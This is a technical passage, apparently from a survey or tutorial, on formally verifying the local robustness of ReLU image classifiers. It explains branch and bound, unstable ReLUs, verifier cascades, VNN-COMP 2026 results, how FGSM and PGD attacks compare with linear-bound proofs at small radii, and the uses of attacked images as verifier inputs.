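The fastest general verifiers do the splitting themselves and use linear bounds on each case. This method, branch and bound, keeps a list of unresolved cases that starts with the whole ball. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban describe it as a loop:

1. Take a case from the list and search for a counterexample. If there is one, answer "violated".
2. Calculate a lower bound on the worst margin in that case. If it is positive, the case is proved.
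3. If it is not, choose an unstable ReLU and replace the case with two new ones, one in which the ReLU's input is at least zero and one in which it is negative.
4. Answer "verified" when the list is empty, or "unproven" if time runs out first.

Within each new case, the chosen ReLU is linear, so the verifier no longer has to approximate it. The example needs two splits:

| Case | Lower bound on the margin | Result |
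|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | −0.05 | Split on h₁ |
| h₁ < 0 | 0.05 | Proved |
| h₁ ≥ 0 | −0.05 | Split on h₂ |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ ≥ 0 | 0.05 | Proved |
| h₁ ≥ 0, h₂ < 0 | 0.05 | Proved |

The three proved cases cover the whole ball, so the image is verified. Splitting on h₁ did not improve the bound where h₁ ≥ 0, because the relaxation of the other ReLU was still too loose there. Where h₁ < 0, the verifier did not need a second split, so it finished with three cases instead of a possible four.

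With enough time, this method always reaches an answer for a ReLU network. Once the verifier has split every unstable ReLU, the network is linear within each case and the verifier can calculate the exact minimum. To do so, it must enforce the conditions that define the case, such as h₁ ≥ 0, because images outside the case could otherwise lower the bound. β-CROWN enforces each condition by adding a multiplier, β.

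Verifiers can also split the range of an input value, as PyRAT does on small problems. In an image with hundreds of pixels, halving the range of one pixel changes little, so splitting ReLUs is usually far more efficient.

The choice of ReLU also matters. Ferrari and colleagues estimate how much each split would improve the bound and divide by the cost of computing it. They tested this and MN-BaB's other components on a CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 ReLUs, using 100 images, a radius of 1/255 and a limit of 600 seconds per image:

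| Method | Verified | Mean time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear bounds, no splitting | 30% | 0.4 s |
| The same, with constraints on groups of ReLUs | 39% | 13.2 s |
| Linear bounds with splitting | 42% | 247.1 s |
| Group constraints and splitting | 47% | 212.8 s |
| The same, with the new choice of ReLU | 55% | 170.7 s |

The network classified 84% of the clean images correctly, and its true robust accuracy was at most 75%. The best version left 20% of the images undecided. Group constraints took longer to compute, but they reduced the number of cases by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so adding them to splitting saved time overall.

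### Why unstable ReLUs drive the cost

Each split can double the number of cases, so n unstable ReLUs can produce up to 2ⁿ cases. No known method always avoids this growth, because a ReLU network can encode NP-complete logic problems.

One such puzzle is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C". Ladner and colleagues describe a set of verification problems built from these puzzles. Each input of the network stands for one variable, with 0 for false and 1 for true. One way to encode the example clause is the unit

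ReLU(1 − A − B − (1 − C)),

which outputs 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true. The outputs for all the clauses add up to zero only if every clause is true. The inputs could also take values between 0 and 1, which would be meaningless in the puzzle. To exclude them, the network computes A − ReLU(2A − 1) for each variable, which is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between.

A verifier that could always quickly decide whether some input makes both sums zero could also quickly solve any 3-SAT instance, and therefore any problem in NP. Verification is itself in NP because a counterexample is easy to confirm. Once the on or off state of every ReLU is known, the network is linear, so a standard linear program can do the check.

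NP-completeness describes the worst case, and many problems are much easier in practice. At VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition, four tools solved all 100 of these puzzle networks in 2026, even though the networks had up to 100 variables.

On image classifiers, the number of unstable ReLUs predicts the amount of computation needed better than the total number of ReLUs does. Tjeng and colleagues compared five MNIST networks at radius 0.1. The table gives averages per image, including how many of the nine incorrect classes the bounds alone could rule out.

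| Network | All ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs | Rivals ruled out | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional, certified training | 48,064 | 312 | 6.9 | 46.3 s |
| Small convolutional, certified training | 4,804 | 121 | 6.6 | 3.5 s |
| Small convolutional, adversarial training | 4,804 | 546 | 3.1 | 135.7 s |
| Fully connected, adversarial training | 400 | 55 | 4.8 | 3.7 s |
| Fully connected, certified training | 500 | 298 | 0.0 | 312.4 s |

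The two small convolutional networks have identical architectures, but the one with more unstable ReLUs took almost 40 times as long. The large network has ten times as many ReLUs as the slower of these two but took about a third as long. The number of unstable ReLUs does not fully explain the times, since the 500-unit network was the slowest despite having fewer of them than two of the other networks. This is probably because the solver had to consider all nine rival classes.

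The same verifier reached its 20-minute limit on 0.31% of test images for a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs, at radius 8/255. That figure understates how often the verifier timed out on images that needed a proof, because the network misclassified 73% of the clean images, and those need none. Among the images the network classified correctly, the verifier timed out on about 1.1%.

ReluSplitter, a tool for making harder test problems, provides more direct evidence. It rewrites a network to make stable ReLUs unstable without changing the function the network computes, so every image is exactly as robust as before, but its robustness is harder to prove.

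### Cheap verifiers first

Many verifiers save time by using slower methods only where faster ones fail. For each ReLU, Tjeng and colleagues calculate interval bounds first, and solve a linear program for a tighter range only if those bounds leave the ReLU unstable. A tighter range would not further simplify the encoding of a stable ReLU. Using linear programs from the start raised the average time spent on bounds from 3.4 to 7.7 seconds per image.

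Maleki and Adibi apply the same idea to whole verifiers, which they arrange in a cascade. They first run the verifier that needs the least computation, then pass only the images it does not prove robust to the next verifier. An image counts as certified as soon as any verifier proves it robust.

If the cheap verifier takes time c₁ per image and proves a share p of the images, and the expensive one takes c₂, the average cost of the cascade is

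c₁ + (1 − p)c₂.

Trying linear bounds first saves time on average if the fraction p of images they settle is greater than c₁/c₂, where c₁ is the time per image for linear bounds and c₂ is the time for the slower verifier. Ferrari and colleagues measured 0.4 seconds for linear bounds and 170.7 seconds for the best version of MN-BaB, so linear bounds need to settle more than about one image in 400. In their test, linear bounds verified 30 of 100 images.

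A cascade can also certify more images than its most compute-intensive verifier does alone. In Maleki and Adibi's cascade on the MNIST network mentioned earlier, the verifier that used less compute proved robustness for some images where the other did not. This can happen because verifiers approximate a network in different ways, and an approximation that takes more compute is not necessarily tighter on every image.

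The gain in certified accuracy depends on every verifier in the cascade being sound. If one wrongly returns "verified", no later verifier checks the image.

Complete verifiers can use cascades too. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, first searches for counterexamples, then tries two increasingly precise approximations and, where possible, finishes with an exact method. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban's version of OVAL passes some cases to a mixed-integer solver, before any splitting on very small networks and only when a case has no unstable ReLUs left on harder networks.

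### VNN-COMP

The competition compares verifiers on cloud machines of equal cost. Each query has a time limit, and tools earn nothing extra for finishing early. The penalty for wrong answers is so large that guessing would raise a tool's score only if more than 93.75% of its guesses were correct. The organisers rescale the points on each benchmark, a set of related queries, so that the best tool scores 100.

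The competition organisers tightened the rules for counterexamples in 2026. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that exceeded the stated limits by a small tolerance, so in principle a proof and a counterexample for the same query could both count as correct. Now the input must respect the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed software version. If the network's output falls short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still receives its points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's proof.

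VNN-COMP 2025 had eight teams and 16 benchmarks in its main track (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 24 main benchmarks with 3,373 queries. The table shows the top four tools and SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that came ninth.

| Tool | Score | Verified | Violated | Wrong or invalid answers |
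|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN combines the linear bounds and splitting described above and runs them on a graphics processor. It answered about 94% of the queries correctly. Vibecheck uses similar methods, and its developers at Stony Brook University had the AI coding tool Claude Code write it over two months. NeuralSAT shows how severe the penalty is. On a benchmark of sentence classifiers it gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong or invalid ones, and scored zero.

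SuperSimple runs PGD, then CROWN, then α-CROWN, and never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Much of its success with counterexamples came on the sentence classifiers, where both tools found 662. On the other benchmarks, SuperSimple found 66% as many. The difference in proofs is not due to splitting alone, because SuperSimple also ran without a graphics processor.

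An attack alone can still find most of the counterexamples that any tool finds. One new benchmark uses six image classifiers produced by certified training. In preliminary tests with a limit of 1,000 seconds, α,β-CROWN left 5% of 60,000 queries on these networks undecided, and 14% on the worst network. The organisers' sample of 60 queries deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of them, with 27 proofs and 11 counterexamples. SuperSimple also found 11 counterexamples, but no proofs. On SoundnessBench, whose designers deliberately hid counterexamples from attacks such as PGD, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and SuperSimple found none.

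The rules still treat proofs more leniently than counterexamples. The tool ACT answered "verified" on all 200 queries about vision transformers, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123. No tool produced a counterexample, so ACT received full points. Ladner and colleagues list requiring verifiers to supply proofs that others can check as a longer-term goal.

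## Why attacks and proofs agree more at small radii

Attacks and proofs disagree mostly because some ReLUs switch on or off inside the ball. If the ball is so small that no ReLU switches, the network is exactly linear there. One sign step against each rival class then finds the lowest margins in the ball, and a verifier that uses linear bounds calculates the same values. In larger balls more ReLUs switch, so attacks can miss adversarial examples and fast proof methods can fail to certify robust images.

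### Balls with no unstable ReLU

If every ReLU is stable, the network computes only weighted sums, so each class score is a linear function of the pixels plus a constant. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out this function by multiplying the layers' weights together and leaving out the units that are off. Running the network once on the clean image determines which units are off.

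The margin over rival class j, written m_j, is then linear too. Let g be its gradient at the clean image x, which is the same everywhere in the ball. Changing the pixels by δ₁, …, δₙ gives

m_j(x + δ) = m_j(x) + g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

As in the derivation of FGSM, the terms are independent of one another. Each can fall as low as −ε|gᵢ|, so

lowest m_j in the ball = m_j(x) − ε‖∇m_j(x)‖₁,

where the L1 norm ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The image x − ε · sign(∇m_j(x)) has exactly this margin.

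This image is the result of an FGSM step that lowers one margin instead of raising the loss. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) describes the same formula as the last step of a linear-bound proof. When every ReLU is stable, the verifier needs no approximation as it works backward through the network, so its linear function equals the margin.

With ten classes, nine sign steps, one for each rival class, are therefore enough to decide local robustness. Any of the nine resulting images with a negative margin is a counterexample. If there are none, the network is robust, because each image is the worst one in the ball for its rival class. A failed attack is then a proof, but only if every ReLU has already been shown to be stable, which the attack does not check.

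Pixels close to black or white have less than ε of room in one direction. Clipping the sign step to the valid range still gives the worst image, because the pixels remain independent, but the formula above then gives a value that is slightly too low.

Setting the lowest margin to zero gives the critical radius, which is the smallest value of m_j(x)/‖∇m_j(x)‖₁ over all rival classes j. Suppose an MNIST image of an 8 has a margin of 1.3 over "3", and the 784 entries of that margin's gradient have an average absolute value of 0.05. The gradient's L1 norm is 784 × 0.05 = 39.2, so the margin over "3" reaches zero at a radius of 1.3/39.2 ≈ 0.033.

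That answer is valid only if the network is still linear at 0.033. Replacing the margin in the same formula with a ReLU's input h gives the distance at which that ReLU switches, |h(x)|/‖∇h(x)‖₁. The smallest such distance is the radius of the largest ball in which the network is linear. Croce and colleagues compare this radius with the critical radius that the linear formula predicts. If the predicted radius is smaller, it is exact. If a ReLU switches first, the network is guaranteed to be robust up to the switching distance, but the formula proves nothing beyond it.

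In ordinary networks, a ReLU nearly always switches before the predicted class changes. Croce and colleagues tested nine conventionally trained networks on handwritten digits, traffic signs and pictures of clothing, measuring distances in the L2 norm. The linear formula gave the exact critical radius for 0% to 1.12% of test images, depending on the network. Training that pushed the switching points away from the images raised that share to 99.97% for one traffic-sign network with a single hidden layer, but it stayed at 0% for a convolutional network on the same data.

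### Beyond the linear region

An attack can stay reliable after the first ReLU switches, because one switch in a network with thousands of ReLUs may barely change the gradient. Suppose that everywhere in the ball, the gradient of a margin is within η of its value at the clean image, measured in the L1 norm. The margin of any image in the ball then differs from the linear prediction by at most ηε, so the sign step's margin is at most 2ηε above the true minimum. Since η shrinks along with the radius ε, this gap shrinks faster than the radius.

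*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that networks with random weights are very likely to be close to linear in a relatively large ball, if their depth is constant and their layers' widths are not too different. As a consequence, one gradient step can be enough to find an adversarial example, which *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves for random two-layer networks. The second paper also points out that one-step attacks do not work on every network.

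Trained networks also provide some evidence. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compared the true range of a network's outputs with the range given by interval bounds. They call the ratio of the two widths the tightness, so a tightness of 1 means the interval bounds are exact. They calculated it for a vanishingly small ball, where the network is linear, and then with an exact solver at practical radii. For small MNIST networks trained at radius 0.05, the two results differed by at most 0.5% up to that radius and by 2.2% at 0.1. The linear description was still accurate at radii where some ReLUs had probably switched.

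The same work shows that interval bounds can be loose even in a small ball. Suppose two hidden units compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, both ReLUs stay on, and the next layer adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which can change by at most 2ε in either direction. Interval bounds allow a change of 2ε in each unit and therefore 4ε in the sum, because they treat the two units as independent and miss that x₂ cancels out. The tightness is 0.5 at every radius, even though no ReLU is unstable.

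In larger networks, much more cancels out. Mao and colleagues calculate a tightness of about 0.056 for a two-layer linear network with 500 hidden units and random weights, and prove that tightness falls exponentially with depth. *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* (2024) similarly proves that interval bounds grow exponentially with depth in linear layers that preserve distances, even when the true range does not grow. A CIFAR-10 network that Mao and colleagues trained on PGD-attacked images at 2/255 had a tightness of only 0.001.

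Interval bounds can prove robustness in a small enough ball if the clean image's margins are positive. In the linear case, however, if a margin has a tightness of 0.001, they can't prove robustness beyond a thousandth of the critical radius. Linear bounds do not fail this early.

### Why an untargeted step can miss

The result for linear networks requires a separate sign step against each rival. Ordinary FGSM takes one step along the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, which combines all the rivals:

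∇L = −(p₁∇m₁ + p₂∇m₂ + …),

where p_j is the probability that the network assigns to rival j. With only one rival, the step's direction is the same as for the margin, so FGSM is exact. With two or more, the likeliest rival can dominate the sum even if another rival's margin would reach zero sooner.

Take a linear classifier with three classes, and let x be the change to a single pixel. The margins over the two rivals are

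m₁(x) = 1 + 10x and m₂(x) = 3 − 40x,

and the radius is 0.08. Rival 1 is closer at the clean image, with a probability of 0.26 against 0.035 for rival 2. The loss gradient is about −(0.26 × 10 − 0.035 × 40) = −1.2, so FGSM darkens the pixel by 0.08. The margins there are 0.2 and 6.2, and the label is still correct. Brightening the pixel by 0.08 instead lowers the margin over rival 2 to −0.2, which is a misclassification.

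Random starts help, but not reliably. In this example, the loss has its minimum at x ≈ 0.012. PGD moves towards the adversarial examples only if it starts above that point, which happens with probability about 0.42.

Gowal and colleagues measured how often this problem occurs in a million random linear classifiers with three classes. They ran PGD with two random starts and an untargeted loss based on the smallest margin. It found a misclassified input in 96.16% of the cases where one existed, and in 92.39% of those where only one of the two rival classes was reachable. Running the attack once against each rival class succeeded every time, and they prove that it always does for linear classifiers. In their experiments with more classes, untargeted PGD also did worst when few rival classes were reachable, which is the usual situation for an accurate classifier.

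### A worked example

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show what changes as the ball grows. Let x again be the change to one pixel, so the clean image is at x = 0, and let the margin over the only rival be

m(x) = −0.7 + ReLU(x + 1) − 4 · ReLU(x − 0.1).

At the clean image, the first ReLU outputs 1 and the second outputs 0, so the margin is 0.3. The second ReLU switches on at x = 0.1, which gives two linear pieces:

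- m(x) = 0.3 + x for x between −1 and 0.1
- m(x) = 0.7 − 3x for x above 0.1

The margin rises to 0.4 at x = 0.1 and then falls steeply. It reaches zero at x = −0.3 and at x = 7/30 ≈ 0.233. The critical radius is the distance from x = 0 to the closer of these points, which is 7/30.

FGSM uses only the gradient at x = 0. The second ReLU is off there and contributes nothing, so the gradient gives no sign of the steep fall to the right. The margin's slope is +1, and FGSM moves left to x = −ε. Interval bounds again combine extremes that no single image reaches: the first ReLU's lowest output, at x = −ε, and the second's highest, at x = ε. For radii between 0.1 and 1, their lower bound is

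−0.7 + (1 − ε) − 4(ε − 0.1) = 0.7 − 5ε,

which is positive only below ε = 0.14. The table compares both methods with the true lowest margin.

| Radius | Margin that FGSM finds | True lowest margin | Interval lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.04 | −0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.55 |
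| 0.32 | −0.02 | −0.26 | −0.90 |

At radii up to 0.1, no ReLU is unstable and all three values agree. Between 0.1 and 0.14, the interval bound is too low but still proves robustness. From 0.14 to 0.233, the network is still robust, but the interval bound no longer proves it. FGSM finds the true worst image up to 0.2, above which the worst image is on the other side of the ball. Adversarial examples exist above 0.233, but FGSM finds them only above 0.3.

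PGD from the clean image also moves left and fails in the same range. A random start can help. At ε = 0.25, PGD moves right from any start above 0.1 and reaches x = 0.25, where the margin is −0.05. From any lower start, it moves left and ends at x = −0.25, where the margin is 0.05. A uniformly random start lies above 0.1 with probability 0.15/0.50 = 0.30, so ten independent starts find the error with probability 1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97. More steps from each start would not change this probability. Testing random images without following the gradient would work much less often, because only about 3% of the ball is misclassified.

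Linear bounds give the exact answer here. At ε = 0.25, the second ReLU's input ranges from −0.35 to 0.15, and the upper line over that range is 0.3x + 0.075. Substituting it gives

m(x) ≥ 0.3 + x − 4(0.3x + 0.075) = −0.2x.

The lowest value is −0.05 at x = 0.25, which is also the true minimum. Running the network on that image confirms the counterexample.

The bound is exact because the margin is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right. A concave function of one input has its minimum at one end of the range, and the line −0.2x joins the margin's values at the two ends. With more inputs, concavity does not guarantee an exact bound. The two-pixel network in the previous section also has a concave margin, but its linear bound was −0.05, while the true minimum was 0.05. Its two ReLUs reach the ends of their ranges at different corners of the ball, so no single image makes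 both upper lines exact.

A verifier can also find the counterexample by checking the linear regions one at a time, as Fromherz, Fredrikson and colleagues (2020) do in *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification*. In the clean image's region, the margin would reach zero at a distance of 0.3, which is outside the ball of radius 0.25. The second ReLU switches at a distance of 0.1, inside the ball, so the verifier moves on to the region beyond it. There the margin is 0.7 − 3x and reaches zero at 0.233, so the ball contains misclassified inputs. If the verifier had run out of regions to check before finding a counterexample, the network would have been robust within the ball.

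A small ball meets few regions, so this search can be fast. At radius 0.01, the method of Fromherz and colleagues decided between 88 and 95 of 100 inputs on each of six networks with 60 to 1,000 ReLUs, with median times below 0.1 seconds. A complete verifier decided all 100 inputs on every network.

### How unstable ReLUs multiply

The example has no unstable ReLU up to a radius of 0.1, one from 0.1 to 1, and two above that. In any network, the number of unstable ReLUs never falls as the radius grows, because a larger ball contains every image in the smaller one.

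Tjeng and colleagues measured the increase on three of the MNIST networks from the previous section, all trained for robustness at radius 0.1. They kept the weights fixed, varied the radius and counted the ReLUs that they could not prove stable. The count rose on all three networks. On the small convolutional network with certified training, it rose sharply as soon as the radius passed 0.102, with no comparable jump on the other two. Training had kept most of that network's ReLUs stable up to roughly that radius. A verifier's speed at the training radius may therefore be a poor guide to its speed at a slightly larger one.

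This effect can be hard to see in published tables if each row uses a network trained for its own radius. Tjeng and colleagues list four networks with this small architecture, trained and tested at radii of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The networks have about 121, 116, 151 and 173 possibly unstable ReLUs, respectively, so the number hardly seems to depend on the radius.

Linear bounds get worse as the perturbation radius grows because more ReLUs need an approximation and each approximation is less accurate. If a ReLU's input ranges from −r to r, the upper line exceeds the ReLU's true output by up to r/2, and r grows with the perturbation radius. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues (2023), in *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations*, describe one widely used approximation of this kind as very tight at small radii and loose at larger ones.

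Fast proofs fail at radii well below the critical radius. On small MNIST networks with conventional training, Tjeng and colleagues compared several incomplete verifiers with the exact distance to the nearest image that the network gives a chosen wrong label. On average, the best verifier could prove robustness to less than half that distance. These methods might therefore prove a network robust only to 0.05 when it is actually robust to 0.1.

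Complete verifiers can close the remaining gap, but their running time can rise steeply. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2022), in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, timed verifiers on sets of images that differed in properties such as brightness or hue. For small networks or small sets, the time was roughly constant. Once a set was large enough for the verifier to need extra refinement steps, the time grew approximately exponentially with the set's size. These sets are not L∞ balls, but the verifiers used the same kinds of linear approximation.

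*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) reports that the verified share of images also falls as the radius grows for networks with ordinary adversarial training. Attacks also become less reliable at larger radii, where PGD missed more vulnerable images in Tjeng and colleagues' tests.

### Radii in grey levels

Neighbouring grey levels in an 8-bit image are 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 apart when pixel values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the number of values a pixel of medium brightness can take at common radii.

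| Radius | Largest change, in whole grey levels | Possible 8-bit values |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.0039 | 0 | 1 |
| 1/255 ≈ 0.0039 | 1 | 3 |
| 2/255 ≈ 0.0078 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 5 |
| 8/255 ≈ 0.031 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 51 |
| 0.3 | 76 | 153 |

Two different 8-bit images must differ by at least 1/255 in some pixel, so a ball with a smaller radius around an 8-bit image contains no other 8-bit image. If the network classifies the clean image correctly, no 8-bit image in the ball is misclassified, and no proof is necessary. At a radius of 1/255 or more, the ball contains too many 8-bit images to check one by one. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, there are more than 10⁹⁰⁰.

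A certificate for a radius below 1/255 is useful only when the inputs vary continuously. Sensor readings can vary this way, as in the collision-avoidance networks that Katz and colleagues verified. Images can too, if software resizes or filters them and passes the unrounded results to the network, or if an attacker can submit them directly as decimal numbers.

A radius of a few grey levels can still be large for some networks. Croce and colleagues tested an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, or two grey levels. Attacks reduced its accuracy to 47.5%, but the verifiers certified only 11.5% of the images, leaving 36% undecided. The sharp rise in unstable ReLUs that Tjeng and colleagues found began only half a grey level above the training radius. Whether a ball is small enough for attacks and proofs to agree depends on how far the image is from the points where the network's ReLUs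 switch.

Radii also depend on how a program scales the pixels. A radius of 8/255 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, and 16/255 on a scale from −1 to 1. Many networks take normalised images, which the program produces by subtracting the average brightness from each pixel and dividing by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25, a change of 8/255 in brightness becomes 32/255 after normalisation. Someone who enters 8/255 as the radius for the normalised image therefore tests changes of only up to 2/255 in the original, and both accuracy under attack and certified accuracy will look too high.

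Programs often normalise red, green and blue separately in colour images, so a single radius on the normalised scale allows a different change in brightness for each colour. To apply the same limit to all three, the user has to divide the original radius by each colour's standard deviation. De Bartolomeis and colleagues, for example, give a radius of 2/255 for CIFAR-10 and also normalise each colour channel, so anyone comparing their results with others has to check which scale the radius refers to.

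## Attacked images as inputs to a verifier

A verifier can analyse an attacked image like any other input. Researchers have used attacked images in verification in four ways, and a proof means something different in each.

| Role of the attacked image | Set that the verifier checks | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample | Ball around the clean image | Nothing, because the attack has already refuted robustness |
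| Centre | New ball around the attacked image | The label is constant near the attacked image |
| Direction | Images on the line from the clean image to the attacked one | The label is correct on that part of the line |
| Seed | Region built around several attacked images | The network misclassifies the whole region |

### Counterexamples

Most verifiers run an attack first to look for a counterexample. According to *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026), attacks such as PGD often settle the non-robust cases quickly, so the robust cases are harder.

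A known counterexample can also test a verifier, since any verifier that returns "verified" despite it has a bug. *SoundnessBench* (2024) hides such counterexamples by picking an image in the ball and training a network to misclassify it while resisting attacks on the rest of the ball.

Verifiers can also supply counterexamples for training. *On Improving Deep Active Learning with Formal Verification* (2025) studies active learning, in which a program chooses which images a person should label. After finding each counterexample, the verifier excludes a small region around it and searches again, which produces several different counterexamples for one clean image. The method adds them all to the training set with the clean image's label. FGSM can also produce several images if the user varies ε, but they all lie along one gradient direction.

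### A new ball around the attacked image

To verify a ball around an attacked image, the user has to choose which label the network should give inside it. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* requires the true label, while *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) requires only the label the network predicts at the centre. The two requirements agree on clean images that the network classifies correctly, but they can give opposite answers on successful attacks.

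If the verifier is given the true label, every successfully attacked image fails verification at any radius, because the network already misclassifies the centre of the ball. If it is given the predicted label, a "verified" result proves that the network makes the same mistake throughout the ball. A count of verified attacked images therefore cannot be interpreted unless the study states which label it used and how many attacks succeeded.

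On the one-pixel network from the previous section, FGSM at radius 0.32 darkens the pixel by 0.32, and the network misclassifies the result. The label changes back at a perturbation of −0.30 from the original image, so the attacked image has a critical radius of 0.02. In a ball of radius 0.01 around the attacked image, a complete verifier returns "violated" for the true label and "verified" for the predicted one. At radius 0.05, it returns "violated" for both.

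Two bounds limit what the new ball can add. The first applies to successful attacks. Suppose the network classifies the clean image x correctly and misclassifies the attacked image x′, at distance d ≤ ε. A ball of radius d around x′ contains x, which has a different label. Images slightly closer to x′ than x also have the correct label, because the margins at x are positive. Therefore

critical radius of x′ < d ≤ ε.

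No successfully attacked image can be verified at the full attack radius, for any network. In the one-pixel example, the critical radius of 0.02 is far below the limit of 0.32.

The second bound applies when a verifier has already certified the clean image up to radius R. Take any image z at distance d < R from it. By the triangle inequality, an image within R − d of z is at most d + (R − d) = R from the clean image, so it has the certified label. Therefore

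critical radius of z ≥ R − d.

If a digit is certified to 0.10 and an attack moves it by 0.06, the attacked image is robust to at least 0.04. Running the verifier on the attacked image at 0.04 or less would only repeat part of the original proof.

A new ball can add information when the verifier could not certify the clean image and the attack failed. But it covers very little of the original ball. Suppose FGSM changes all 784 pixels of a digit by exactly ε, and a verifier then certifies a ball of radius ε/10 around the result. If FGSM brightened a pixel by ε, the new ball lets it vary from 0.9ε to 1.1ε above its original value. Only the part from 0.9ε to ε lies in the original ball, where the pixel can vary over a range of 2ε. The overlap is one twentieth of that range for each pixel, so the share of the original ball that the proof covers is

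(1/20)^784 ≈ 10^−1020.

Many MNIST pixels are pure black and can only get brighter, which halves their original range and raises the share of it that the proof covers to one tenth. Even if all 784 pixels were black, the proof would cover only 10^−784 of the ball.

Errors are more likely in this corner than at a random point, so checking it is more useful than its volume alone would suggest. But if the network is linear in the ball and has only one rival class, running it once on the attacked image is enough to tell whether there is an error.

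### Directions

An attack can also reduce the number of ways in which the verifier lets an image vary. Tran, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars*, describe a set of images as

c + α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + αₘvₘ,

where c is a fixed image, the v's are images that describe possible changes, and linear inequalities limit the coefficients α. They call this an ImageStar. An L∞ ball around a digit needs 784 change images, one per pixel. If the only change image is the difference between an attacked image and the clean one, the set is part of the straight line between them.

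Tran and colleagues used this second form to verify VGG16 and VGG19, two large classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They attacked 20 photographs of bell peppers with DeepFool, which looks for a small change that causes an error. They then checked images of the form

clean + (l + δ) × (attacked − clean), with 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max.

Here l is the fraction of the attack already applied, and δ_max is the length of the segment to verify. The approximate method proved that VGG16 gave the correct label for 17 of the 20 photographs at each of l = 0.96, 0.97 and 0.98. For VGG19, it did so for all 20 at 0.96 and 0.97, and for 19 at 0.98.

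These segments were extremely short, because δ_max was 10⁻⁷ or 2 × 10⁻⁷. If the attack changed a pixel by 10 grey levels, that pixel would vary by at most two millionths of a grey level within the segment. The proofs therefore add little to what running the network once at each value of l would show. They show that the method could handle networks of this size, but they do not cover most of the line or the surrounding ball.

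On one photograph, Tran and colleagues also compared the approximate method with an exact one. At 98% of the attack, the exact method found that VGG19 classified the pepper as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown". Both methods took a little over a minute on the shorter segment. At 50% of the attack, both verified the longer segment, but the exact method took 1,770 seconds and the approximate one took 197.

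Tests of the ImageStar verification method used larger sets of images, defined by darkening bright pixels in MNIST digits. In one test, each pixel with a value of at least 240 out of 255, about 25 per image, could take any value from zero to 1.5% of its original value. The attack determined which pixels changed and roughly how dark they became, and the verifier checked all the possible values within that range. On a medium-sized network, ImageStar proved 88 of 100 such sets robust, compared with 38 for a version of an earlier linear-bound method.

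### Regions that are entirely misclassified

A successful attack gives one misclassified image. Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, extend it to a region in which the network provably misclassifies every image. Their method, PARADE, works as follows for changes in pixel brightness:

1. Run PGD many times and collect images that the network assigns to the same wrong class.
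2. Draw a box around them, with a separate range for each pixel.
3. Calculate a linear lower bound on the wrong class's lead over every other class. If it is positive throughout the box, stop.
4. Otherwise, shrink the box to reduce the amount by which the bound falls below zero, and return to step 3.

In step 4, a linear program chooses the new ranges to maximize their total width. PARADE doesn't require a positive bound immediately, because the approximation becomes more accurate as the box shrinks. Removing everything that the first bound leaves unverified would make the final box unnecessarily small.

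The table covers the first 100 test images of each dataset. A "target" pairs a clean image with a wrong class for which PGD succeeded. The simpler method shrinks every pixel's range by the same amount. A region counts as a success if it contains more than 1,000 images. The sizes are medians.

| Network | Radius | Targets | Successes, simpler method | Successes, PARADE | Images in a PARADE box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
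| MNIST, fully connected | 0.045 | 53 | 41 | 53 | 10^121 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | 0.12 | 32 | 31 | 32 | 10^494 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 0.05 | 29 | 15 | 28 | 10^137 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 0.006 | 44 | 28 | 44 | 10^486 |
| CIFAR-10, large convolutional | 0.008 | 36 | 26 | 36 | 10^573 |

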